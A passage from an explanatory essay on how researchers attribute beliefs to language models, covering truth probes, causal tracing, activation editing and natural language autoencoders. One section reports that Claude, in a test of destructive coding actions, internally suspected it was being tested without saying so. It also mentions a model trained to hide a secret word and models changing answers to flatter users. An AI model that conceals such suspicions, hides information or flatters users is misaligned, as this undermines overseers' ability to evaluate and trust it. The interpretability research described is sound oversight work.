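The decisions could add information even if the models weren't holding anything back. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that one would not influence the other. If each answer is a slightly noisy reading of the same belief, two readings will be more informative than one, even when the model reports its belief as well as it can. That would also fit Smolin and Wilder's results. When they combined all 16 answers into one estimate of the hidden number, a capable model's decisions revealed little more about the truth.

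Passing the test would not prove much either. Yamin and colleagues show that a model that passes both checks is indistinguishable, on those cases, from some nearly rational agent that believes what it says. But a sophisticated liar could also pass, and so could a model with a private scale for percentages. If the model always said "20 percent" when its credence was 0.5, and shifted its other reports to match, its reports would contain just as much information and would still change in step with its actions. The test can show that a stated number is a good summary of what the model knows about the patient, but not which credence the number stands for.

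### Training a model to be coherent

Developers could train models until their statements and choices match. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one case, a student has failed every course so far. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out would cost 1,000. The model should therefore offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9 percent.

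Before training, the models did badly at this. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same answer. They also changed the probability when the costs appeared, though the costs were not evidence about the student. When the researchers left out one or both costs, so that no probability was enough to determine a decision, the models identified what information they had in only 11 to 43 percent of cases.

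To make the training examples, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for its probability without mentioning any costs, and averaged five answers. They then trained the model to repeat that average and choose the action that followed from it. They never told it whether the student had really dropped out. Among models trained to write out the calculation, the three best contradicted themselves less than 2 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problem. The improvement mostly carried over to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of cases when tested on an entirely new class of descriptions.

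After this training, the credence the model states predicts its decisions much better. On an interpretationist view, the trained model may really have that credence, because attributing it now helps predict what the model does. But the training achieved this by changing the model, so we have learned nothing about what it believed beforehand.

The change could also make the model's decisions worse. In the earlier example, a model said "30 percent" about each of 100 patients, though its decisions picked out most of the ones who were ill. If we train it to act on its stated number, it will treat all 100 alike. Its words will then match its choices, but only because it has stopped using information that had helped it pick out the ill patients. This is a particular risk with weak models, whose stated probabilities were the poorest summaries of their other answers in Smolin and Wilder's study.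 Yamin and colleagues write that their measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy".

Andrews proposes training on coherence more broadly, with penalties taken from theorems in decision theory. One penalty uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. It would then spend $1.20 and be certain to get back only $1. The penalty grows with the guaranteed loss for a given stake, and calculating it doesn't require knowing whether it rained.

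A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti guarantees that probabilities with no penalty form a coherent set of credences, but not that they are sensible. Andrews points out that a coherent model's beliefs and utilities "could be arbitrary". For example, the cart that was almost certain of a fire in the storeroom, and assigned it high utility, would incur no penalty.

Coherence and accuracy seem to go together to some extent. Andrews cites a study by Paleka and colleagues in which models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. Andrews also cites a study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on how events turned out made its forecasts more consistent, though nobody had trained it for consistency. The second result suggests that training for accuracy is a better route to true attributions than training for coherence. A model that learns to track the world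 will tend to become coherent because facts are consistent with one another, whereas a model that learns only to be coherent can do so by making its other answers fit its mistakes.

Training a model to be coherent also weakens coherence as evidence. Agreement between a model's statements and its choices is some evidence of belief because a system without beliefs would be unlikely to produce it by accident. Once developers have trained a model to produce that agreement, we should expect it whether or not the model has beliefs. A developer who wants to keep using such tests should leave some kinds of decision out of the training, then test whether the model still acts on what it says when making those decisions.

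## How do researchers read beliefs from a model's internal states?

Davidson's interpreter has only a speaker's behaviour, while Lewis's has every physical fact about Karl. Lewis admitted that this was not a "real-life task", since nobody knows that much about a person. Chalmers adapts the problem to AI and calls the result computational interpretation. The interpreter tries to work out a network's beliefs and goals from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings. A model's developers have records of nearly all of this information.

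Chalmers aims to produce a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining also believes, in a sense, endlessly many other things, such as that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes. He would also like a log to show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it, and he expects the work to take decades.

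### Information and use

To fill in the log, a researcher needs a rule that maps the numbers in a network to a proposition. Chalmers finds two principles in most philosophical theories of mental content.

The information principle holds that a state represents what it correlates with in the right conditions, such as those in which the system learned. Some cells in the visual system fire when an edge at a particular angle appears, so they represent edges at that angle. The use principle holds that what a state represents depends on what it causes. If boosting a pattern of activity makes a model talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats.

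The information principle works well for things a system can perceive, but it is hard to say what a thought about democracy should correlate with. The use principle works better for abstract thoughts but often leaves several contents possible, as with the cart whose choices fitted two opposite views of the storeroom. Many theories therefore combine the two principles, as do the most convincing experiments on neural networks, which find an internal state that correlates with something and then test whether that state affects what the network does.

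### How a probe works

To find the correlation, researchers usually train a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical procedure:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." (The labels take the ordinary meaning of the English for granted.)
2. Give each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer when the model reaches the full stop. By then, attention has carried information there from the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.
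3. Subtract the average recording from each one, which leaves only the differences between statements.
4. Find a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers so that the formula below gives a result near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones.
5. Test the weights on statements held back from the training.

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The h's are the activations after step 3, and the w's are the weights, which together define a truth direction. Moving the activations along this direction raises s, and so raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

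A simpler kind of probe, the mass-mean probe, takes the average activation for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate and that accuracy peaked in a model's middle layers.

The probe receives only the model's activations, so if it correctly sorts new statements into true and false, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth in that set of statements. But the model may not use it, and it may be something other than truth.

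### Editing an Othello board

Researchers can change a model's activations to test whether it uses the information that probes find in them. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. They never showed it a board, but probes trained on its activations could tell whether each square was black, white or empty.

Next, they took a position in which the probe classified the disc on square e4 as black, changed the activations until the probe classified it as white, and let the network continue. In Othello, a player has to trap an opponent's discs between two of their own, so changing one disc's colour changes which moves are legal. The network's next moves fit a board with a white disc on e4.

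Chalmers takes this as strong grounds for attributing an attitude whose content is the state of the board. The activations carry the information, and the network uses it as one would expect. But Othello is an unusually easy case. Researchers know exactly what is on the board after every move, and they can use the rules to work out what a change should do. If they found a pattern that might be the belief that a footbridge is safe, they would have no such rules for working out what the model should write after the pattern was changed.

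### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing starts from use. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-J, an early language model, to find where it stored facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save all its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it again, but scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower". It no longer answers "Paris".
3. Repeat the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one place, and note which places bring "Paris" back.

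Restoring the activations just before the output worked, as expected, but restoring certain activations in a middle layer also had a large effect. The researchers then edited that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit had changed more than that one answer.

But the edit had changed something narrower than a belief. Chalmers reports that when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily give that answer. Such edits also tend to be tied to particular words, so a model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

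*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies truth probes to personas, cites a finding by Slocum and colleagues that further training can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge. Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal state counts as a belief. A state can meet these standards to varying degrees.

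Accuracy requires the internal state to correctly mark statements as true or false on subjects the model should know about, such as capital cities. String theory would not work as a test because nobody knows the answers. The accuracy requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since the researcher starts by assuming that the model is mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable, as Lewis did, but decided against it because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

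Coherence requires the model's internal state to treat a statement the same way when it is reworded. If the state marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Coherence also applies to combined statements, so if the state marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should mark the two joined by "and" as true.

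Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A truth direction found with statements about cities should also separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. Researchers need this because they most want to use probes where they don't already know which statements are true. For instance, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used truth classifiers to check whether models internally treat their own claims about sentience as true.

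The use condition requires the state to guide what the model writes in the way a belief would. Suppose someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should switch to something worse, like the newspaper. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that use is hard to test in general, because the effects of a belief depend on the model's aims, and a deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

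### Why the early probes failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes met the standard of accuracy on the original statements but failed the standard of coherence when tested on negations.

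Collin Burns and colleagues had used coherence to find a probe without any labels. They looked for a direction in the model's internal states that classified a statement and its negation oppositely, one as true and the other as false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. They argue that too many properties besides truth meet this requirement. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they usually reject its negation, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would also meet it.

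Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made the first major fix to earlier probing methods. They chose places in the model where changing the activations affected its answers, and they trained probes on ordinary and negated statements together. The resulting directions worked on topics the probes hadn't been trained on. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat true statements as false and false ones as true by shifting its activations along the direction when they asked it whether a statement was true.

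To test whether these probes had merely picked up on wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words alone. One trained on ordinary and negated statements about cities scored 50 percent on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96 and 99 percent on two sizes of Llama 2.

In the same recheck, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on statements that one number was larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number was smaller. In the smaller model, the probe got 7 percent right. Because it got nearly every answer backwards, it had detected a real feature other than truth, such as the size order of the two numbers.

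### Why "not" causes trouble

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation in 2024. They found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One direction tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains "not". The other sorts ordinary statements correctly but negated ones backwards, as we would expect if it tracked whether the city and country named in the statement belong together.

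We can see the effect in an invented example where each activation is two numbers. The first number is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The second is positive if the city belongs to the country. We train a mass-mean probe on the first two statements in the table. Subtracting the false activation from the true one gives the direction (2, 4), so a statement's score is 2 times its first number plus 4 times its second. The probe labels a statement "true" if its score is positive.

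| Statement | Correct verdict | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe correctly classifies all the statements it was trained on but gets both negations wrong. Now suppose the first number is the larger one, so that "Paris is in France" has the activation (2, 1). The same training gives the direction (4, 2). "Paris is not in Australia" now has the activation (2, −1) and scores 6, so the probe correctly classifies it as true.

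Poulis and colleagues found this change across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on ordinary statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on their negated versions. By the middle layers, it worked on both.

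The balance between the two directions shifted accordingly. At layer 7, the direction that negation reverses accounted for about 38 percent of the variation connected with truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. So the direction that negation reverses seems to belong to one stage of processing. The model may first represent whether Paris goes with Australia and only later take account of the "not", in which case a probe at layer 7 would miss the effect of the negation.

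### One truth direction or several?

Even in the later layers, the directions have limits. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, close to guessing, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Multi-step arithmetic caused similar trouble.

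This may be weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems. Someone who glances at the list without counting has no belief about how many of the cities are German, and the model may likewise have reached no conclusion by the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, and the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) also links the quality of the reading to what a model knows. In small models, a single direction fell further behind a full probe as the share of facts the model couldn't produce rose.

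When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones, and probes trained without the question did much worse in some layers. The added question presumably didn't change what the model believed about simple facts, such as where Paris is. Researchers who train a probe on bare statements should therefore check that it works on conversations before using it there.

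Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a direction that would work across very different subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five subjects (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But all of these probes nearly failed, with scores around 0.55, on cases in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Ying and colleagues count these changes as lies, although a model could also have deferred to an expert in good faith.

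A probe trained on every kind of case did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of the two. If they are right, a probe's failure on a new subject doesn't show that the model lacks a general direction.

The general direction's success with fiction raises doubt about what it represents. It marks "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, along with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", but a person can agree with both without believing that Frodo existed. The direction may track something like "correct in the relevant setting", which can include statements the model does not believe.

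Ying and colleagues also tested for use, meaning whether the model relies on a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added truth directions to the activations while the model chose between a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 percent, while the general direction, which had done best on uniformity, lowered them by about 7 percent. The effects are small, and the general direction came partly from cases of flattery, which have little to do with factual questions. Still, researchers can't assume that a model relies on the direction that makes the best detector.

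### Watching two answers compete

A truth probe classifies a finished statement as true or false. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) instead followed models as they reasoned towards an answer. For example, they told a model that the capital of France was New York and then asked, "What is the capital of France?"

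To see which answer was more prominent inside the model, the researchers took an activation from the middle of its reasoning and inserted it into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted that activation as containing Paris. They repeated this over many layers and positions, then subtracted the share of activations containing New York from the share containing Paris. The table gives each model's median difference over 300 questions of this kind.

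| Added to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention of New York has a small effect and a claim about the capital has a much larger one, especially when it comes from a better source, which is how evidence should affect a belief. The researchers also amplified the answer the model had not chosen. This moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50 percent by chance.

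The results are good evidence that these internal states help produce the answer, but weaker evidence that the states are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues don't claim that they are. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the response, whether or not the model holds anything to be true. In the last row of the table, telling the model to defer to the user moved the measure further than the encyclopaedia did, even though it gave the model no new facts about France. The instruction may have led the model to represent the concept without changing what it holds to be true, just as an employee told to write "New York" on a form will think of New York whether or not she believes it is the right answer.

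### From single concepts to sentences

A truth probe only tests statements that the researcher supplies, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to ask about. Thought logging would require a more open-ended method.

One attempt uses sparse autoencoders, which re-describe an activation as a combination of a few units from a very large set. Researchers then work out what each unit responds to. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest set had 34 million units. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. But a log of such units would mostly list concepts, and concepts alone don't show which proposition a model represents. The Jacobian lens, which Bownds (2026) describes in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, also yields concepts. It measures an activation's average effect on later output to find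 the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) moved from reading concepts to reading simple propositions. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third identified which name the model had linked with which country, so the result could be "Greg lives in Italy" rather than "Greg, Italy". The method can only find kinds of propositions that the researchers chose beforehand.

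Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained a model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompt contains a question and placeholder symbols, where the researchers insert the activations. In one test, the oracle had to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it. The training requires questions with known answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning that the oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

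### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. They used two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
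3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to match more closely.

They scored the match as follows:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Since the training never checks whether a description is true, the two copies could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the words' ordinary meanings.

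Researchers can also edit the descriptions to change the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the couplet no longer ended with "rabbit", and the most common endings were now "mouse" and "house".

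A second experiment comes closer to showing a belief. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by supplying the word "odd". It seems to have changed what Claude took the situation to be, which then changed its choice of number. This fits Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, though in a toy setting.

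### When the description is wrong

The descriptions contain many false details. One description for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They could show this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check.

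Claims about what a model thinks are harder to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16 percent of cases, descriptions of Claude's internal states showed signs that it suspected it was being tested, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26 percent for a standard set of coding problems and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe Claude's true belief, so they checked that the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as they should if Claude's suspicion was the cause.

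But the suspicion could also come from the verbalizer, which is itself a copy of Claude. An activation might record only that an engineer is having an affair and plans to shut the model down, and the verbalizer might add that this sounds like a test. Making the scenario more realistic would then also make the verbalizer less likely to add this. A better check would be to edit the suspicion out of the description, as the researchers did with the reward, and see whether Claude behaves differently.

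Longer training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly level. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in three other families of models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen reduced these details by training the verbalizer to convey the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims through several changes, including reading multiple layers and positions together. They also tested the descriptions on auditing tasks, such as detecting whether a hint had misled the model. Scores on every task improved early in training, but prolonged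 training could lower some of them.

A description of the footbridge chatbot's activations might mention a cracked cable just before the chatbot writes that the bridge is safe. The engineer should first check the inspection report for a cracked cable, since the verbalizer may have made it up. If the report mentions one, she still knows only that the chatbot has registered it. She can then change "cracked" to "sound" in the description, feed the difference back into the model, and ask it whether a lorry should cross. If the chatbot advised against crossing before the edit and allows it afterwards, it was probably treating the crack as real when it called the bridge safe.

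## Does internal evidence avoid the interdependence of belief and meaning?

An observer who can look inside a system seems able to avoid the interdependence of belief and meaning. If she can tell what an internal state represents from its causes and effects, she can learn what the system believes before she understands anything it says, and then interpret its words by seeing which beliefs go with them. Lewis preferred this order. Davidson objected that behavior without speech reveals too few beliefs in detail, but the system's activations might supply that detail.

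### Reading colour from the lamp system

Suppose an engineer opens up the lamp system. Lamps 1 and 2 are green and lamps 3 and 4 are blue. She finds an internal number that is 3 when the camera faces a green lamp and −3 when it faces a blue one. If she replaces a lamp's bulb with one of the other colour, the number changes to match. The system also has an arm for sorting spare bulbs, which puts green ones in the left tray and blue ones in the right, as it is meant to. If she sets the number to 3 while the arm is holding a blue bulb, the arm puts the bulb in the left tray.

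She has not yet used the word "glim". But the number carries information about green, and the system uses it to treat things as green, so the number meets both principles that Chalmers finds in theories of mental content. She then looks at speech and finds that the same number determines whether the system accepts "Lamp k is glim". She concludes that "glim" means green.

This rules out interpretations that the four answers could not. If the system saw every colour wrongly, the arm would put bulbs in the wrong trays. If "glim" meant blue and the system were lying, there should be a step between the number and the answer that reverses the answer when the system has a reason to mislead. The engineer can look for that step.

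The method can also handle a faulty camera. On teleological theories of content, which Chalmers also discusses, what a state represents depends on what it correlated with while the system was evolving or learning. If the camera later swaps the two colours, blue lamps will produce a 3, but the 3 will still represent green, so the system will be wrong about the lamps.

I think most people would rightly accept the engineer's conclusion for a system this simple, but the conclusion depends on more than the wiring.

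### The fog again

When fog surrounds lamp 2, the number for that lamp drops to −3. The engineer can say that the number represents green and the system has made a mistake, or that it represents "green and not in fog" and the system has made no mistake. This is the same choice an interpreter faced earlier with the word "glim".

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the general problem. In their example, a child or a neural network sees two pairs of pictures, perhaps two diamonds and two smiling faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple method is to compare the diamonds, compare the faces, and then compare the two results. Suppose a network follows this method almost perfectly, but one pair of different faces puts it in the state it normally enters for matching faces,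 and it gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that it mistook the faces for a match. But a more complicated method, with an exception for that pair, would describe the network perfectly, and under that description the state would not misrepresent anything.

To leave room for error, we have to prefer a description that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to do so. The larger system may treat the answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the simpler description may better predict what the network will do next.

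Training history helps decide between two interpretations only if training included cases where they differ. If the lamp system learned entirely in clear air, "green" and "green and not in fog" fit its history equally well. If it also trained in fog, and its trainers corrected it for rejecting green lamps there, the history favours "green".

The lamps make the method look easier than it is for another reason. To work out what an intermediate state represents, Geiger and colleagues assume that we already know what the inputs and outputs represent. That assumption is harmless when the input is light. But a language model's input is text, so a state that responds to "the lamp is green" responds first to words. To conclude that the state is about green lamps, the engineer has to assume something about what those words mean. She is in a better position if the model also receives images, or if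 it is a coding agent whose files she can change.

### Charity in the labels

When researchers label examples to train a truth probe, they assume that the model is right about them and that its words have their usual meanings. They mark "The city of Paris is in France" as true because they know what it means in English and expect the model to know where Paris is. Davidson's interpreter also had to assume that Kurt was usually right, but she used that assumption to work out what his words meant.

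We can see how much the labels contribute by training a probe on the lamp system. Suppose that when the system processes "Lamp k is glim", its activation consists of two numbers. The first is the number for colour, 3 or −3, and the second is 1 if the lamp's number is odd and −1 if it is even. The four activations are therefore (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. A more flexible probe can also multiply the two numbers together. A researcher who doesn't know what "glim" means could label the four sentences in 16 ways, one for each possible extension. The table shows four of them.

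| Meaning she assumes | Lamps she labels "true" | Simple probe | Flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 1, 2 | fits perfectly | fits perfectly |
| blue | 3, 4 | fits perfectly | fits perfectly |
| odd-numbered | 1, 3 | fits perfectly | fits perfectly |
| at either end of the row | 1, 4 | cannot fit | fits perfectly |

The simple probe can fit 14 of the 16 labellings. The flexible one can also fit the remaining two, because the product of the two numbers is 3 for lamps 1 and 4 and −3 for the others. So a perfect score gives the researcher almost no evidence about what "glim" means.

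Interventions help a great deal. If she changes the colour number, the system changes its answer, but changing the other number has no effect. This rules out "odd-numbered" and "at either end of the row". It does not distinguish "green" from "blue", because those two probes read the same number in opposite directions. To choose between them, she has to look at the arm or assume that the system is usually right.

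Herrmann and Levinstein compare the researcher to someone interpreting a foreign speaker. The interpreter starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves quantum computing for later. Once a method works on settled facts, they hope to use it to find a model's false beliefs.

That is a reasonable plan, much like checking a thermometer in ice water before using it on a patient, but it has a drawback if researchers then try to perfect the probe. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The researchers have labelled that statement false, so a probe that correctly detects the model's belief is marked wrong. If they adjust the probe until it classifies the statement as false, they will have trained it to match their own beliefs instead of the model's.

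### Properties that coincide with truth

Even with the right labels, a probe may pick up something other than truth. Besides popular opinion, Herrmann and Levinstein mention whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, and whether scientists accept it. Friedman and Duede add whether it is reasonable, common knowledge or widely believed by experts. On an ordinary test set, all of these properties may give the same labels as truth.

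This happens because researchers have to build the sets from statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, which excludes forecasts and most of philosophy and economics. Among the remaining statements, what is true hardly ever differs from what experts believe. To separate the two, a researcher would need a true statement that experts reject, but if she relies on experts for her labels, she will label it false.

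A researcher can better separate truth from expert opinion by using facts that experts have no opinion about. For example, she could tell a model that she put a coin under the left cup and then moved it to the right one, and test whether the probe marks "The coin is under the right cup" as true. She can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion. But a probe that passes both tests may still track what a well-informed reader of the conversation would say, and a model could represent that without believing it.

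The choice of concept can matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. Friedman and Duede point out that probes of the Othello network gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the discs as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. If you know whose turn it is, you can convert either description into the other. But a researcher who tried only black and white might have wrongly concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

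### When the decoder does the work

In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might follow and look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs and copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable from one run into the other. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network uses that variable.

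The result depends on which maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. This is related to the permutation argument.

One experiment used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". It compared language models with an algorithm that had a variable recording the order of the names. With a flexible map between the two, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task, because the map itself had learned to do it.

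The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps, which do little more than rotate and stretch the activations, came close to a perfect match only once the largest model was fully trained. A linear map is also less able to do the task on its own. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this is a reason to prefer linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. Some networks also store information in more complicated ways.

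Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But the model also has a direction in its activations that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can link the neuron to this direction, so that transplanting "woman" in place of "man" changes "is" to "are". The experiment then appears to show that the model uses gender to choose the number of a verb, though it doesn't. They found such a map in a real model, Pythia 1B, without adding a neuron.

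Unlike that result, their other example could easily have fooled a researcher. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one, because 7 and 4 make 11. The researchers found a part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations that seemed to record whether to carry. If it did, replacing it with the same part from "18 and 11", where nothing carries, should lower the model's answer from 91 to 81, and such transplants worked well. But when they deleted that part, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model seems hardly to have needed it. They acknowledge that a model can sometimes make up for a deleted component, so the deletion is strong evidence but not proof.

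This weakens the case for interventions but doesn't refute it. Changing an internal state and getting the expected output is not enough to show that the model normally uses that state. Researchers should also remove the state and see whether the model performs worse. The Othello experiment and the edits to Claude's descriptions, in which "rabbit" became "mouse", would both be more convincing with this test.

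### Many explanations of one small network

A different problem arises if several explanations pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could check the possibilities one by one. It computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute this function alone, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each part as a set of logical steps. Together, these give more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

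Larger networks had even more explanations. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer, though there was no clear further drop after four operations. That gives some hope for language models, which learn a vast number of tasks, but Méloux and colleagues say someone would have to show that the problem goes away at that scale.

How much this matters for belief depends on what differs between the explanations. In all 45,000, the inputs and the output represent the same things, but the steps in between differ. A developer who wants to know whether a model believes a footbridge is safe may not need to know which steps it went through. But if she wants to know why it believes this, two thought logs with different reasons could both pass her tests. This matters for Chalmers's proposal to add reasons to a thought log. Méloux and colleagues note that one could settle for any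 explanation that allows researchers to predict and control the network. That seems enough for a network that someone will use only on the cases already tested.

### Descriptions in English

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, and a researcher still has to interpret those words, even though she doesn't seem to have to choose labels or algorithms. For example, if the verbalizer writes "cracked cable", she takes the phrase to mean a cracked cable.

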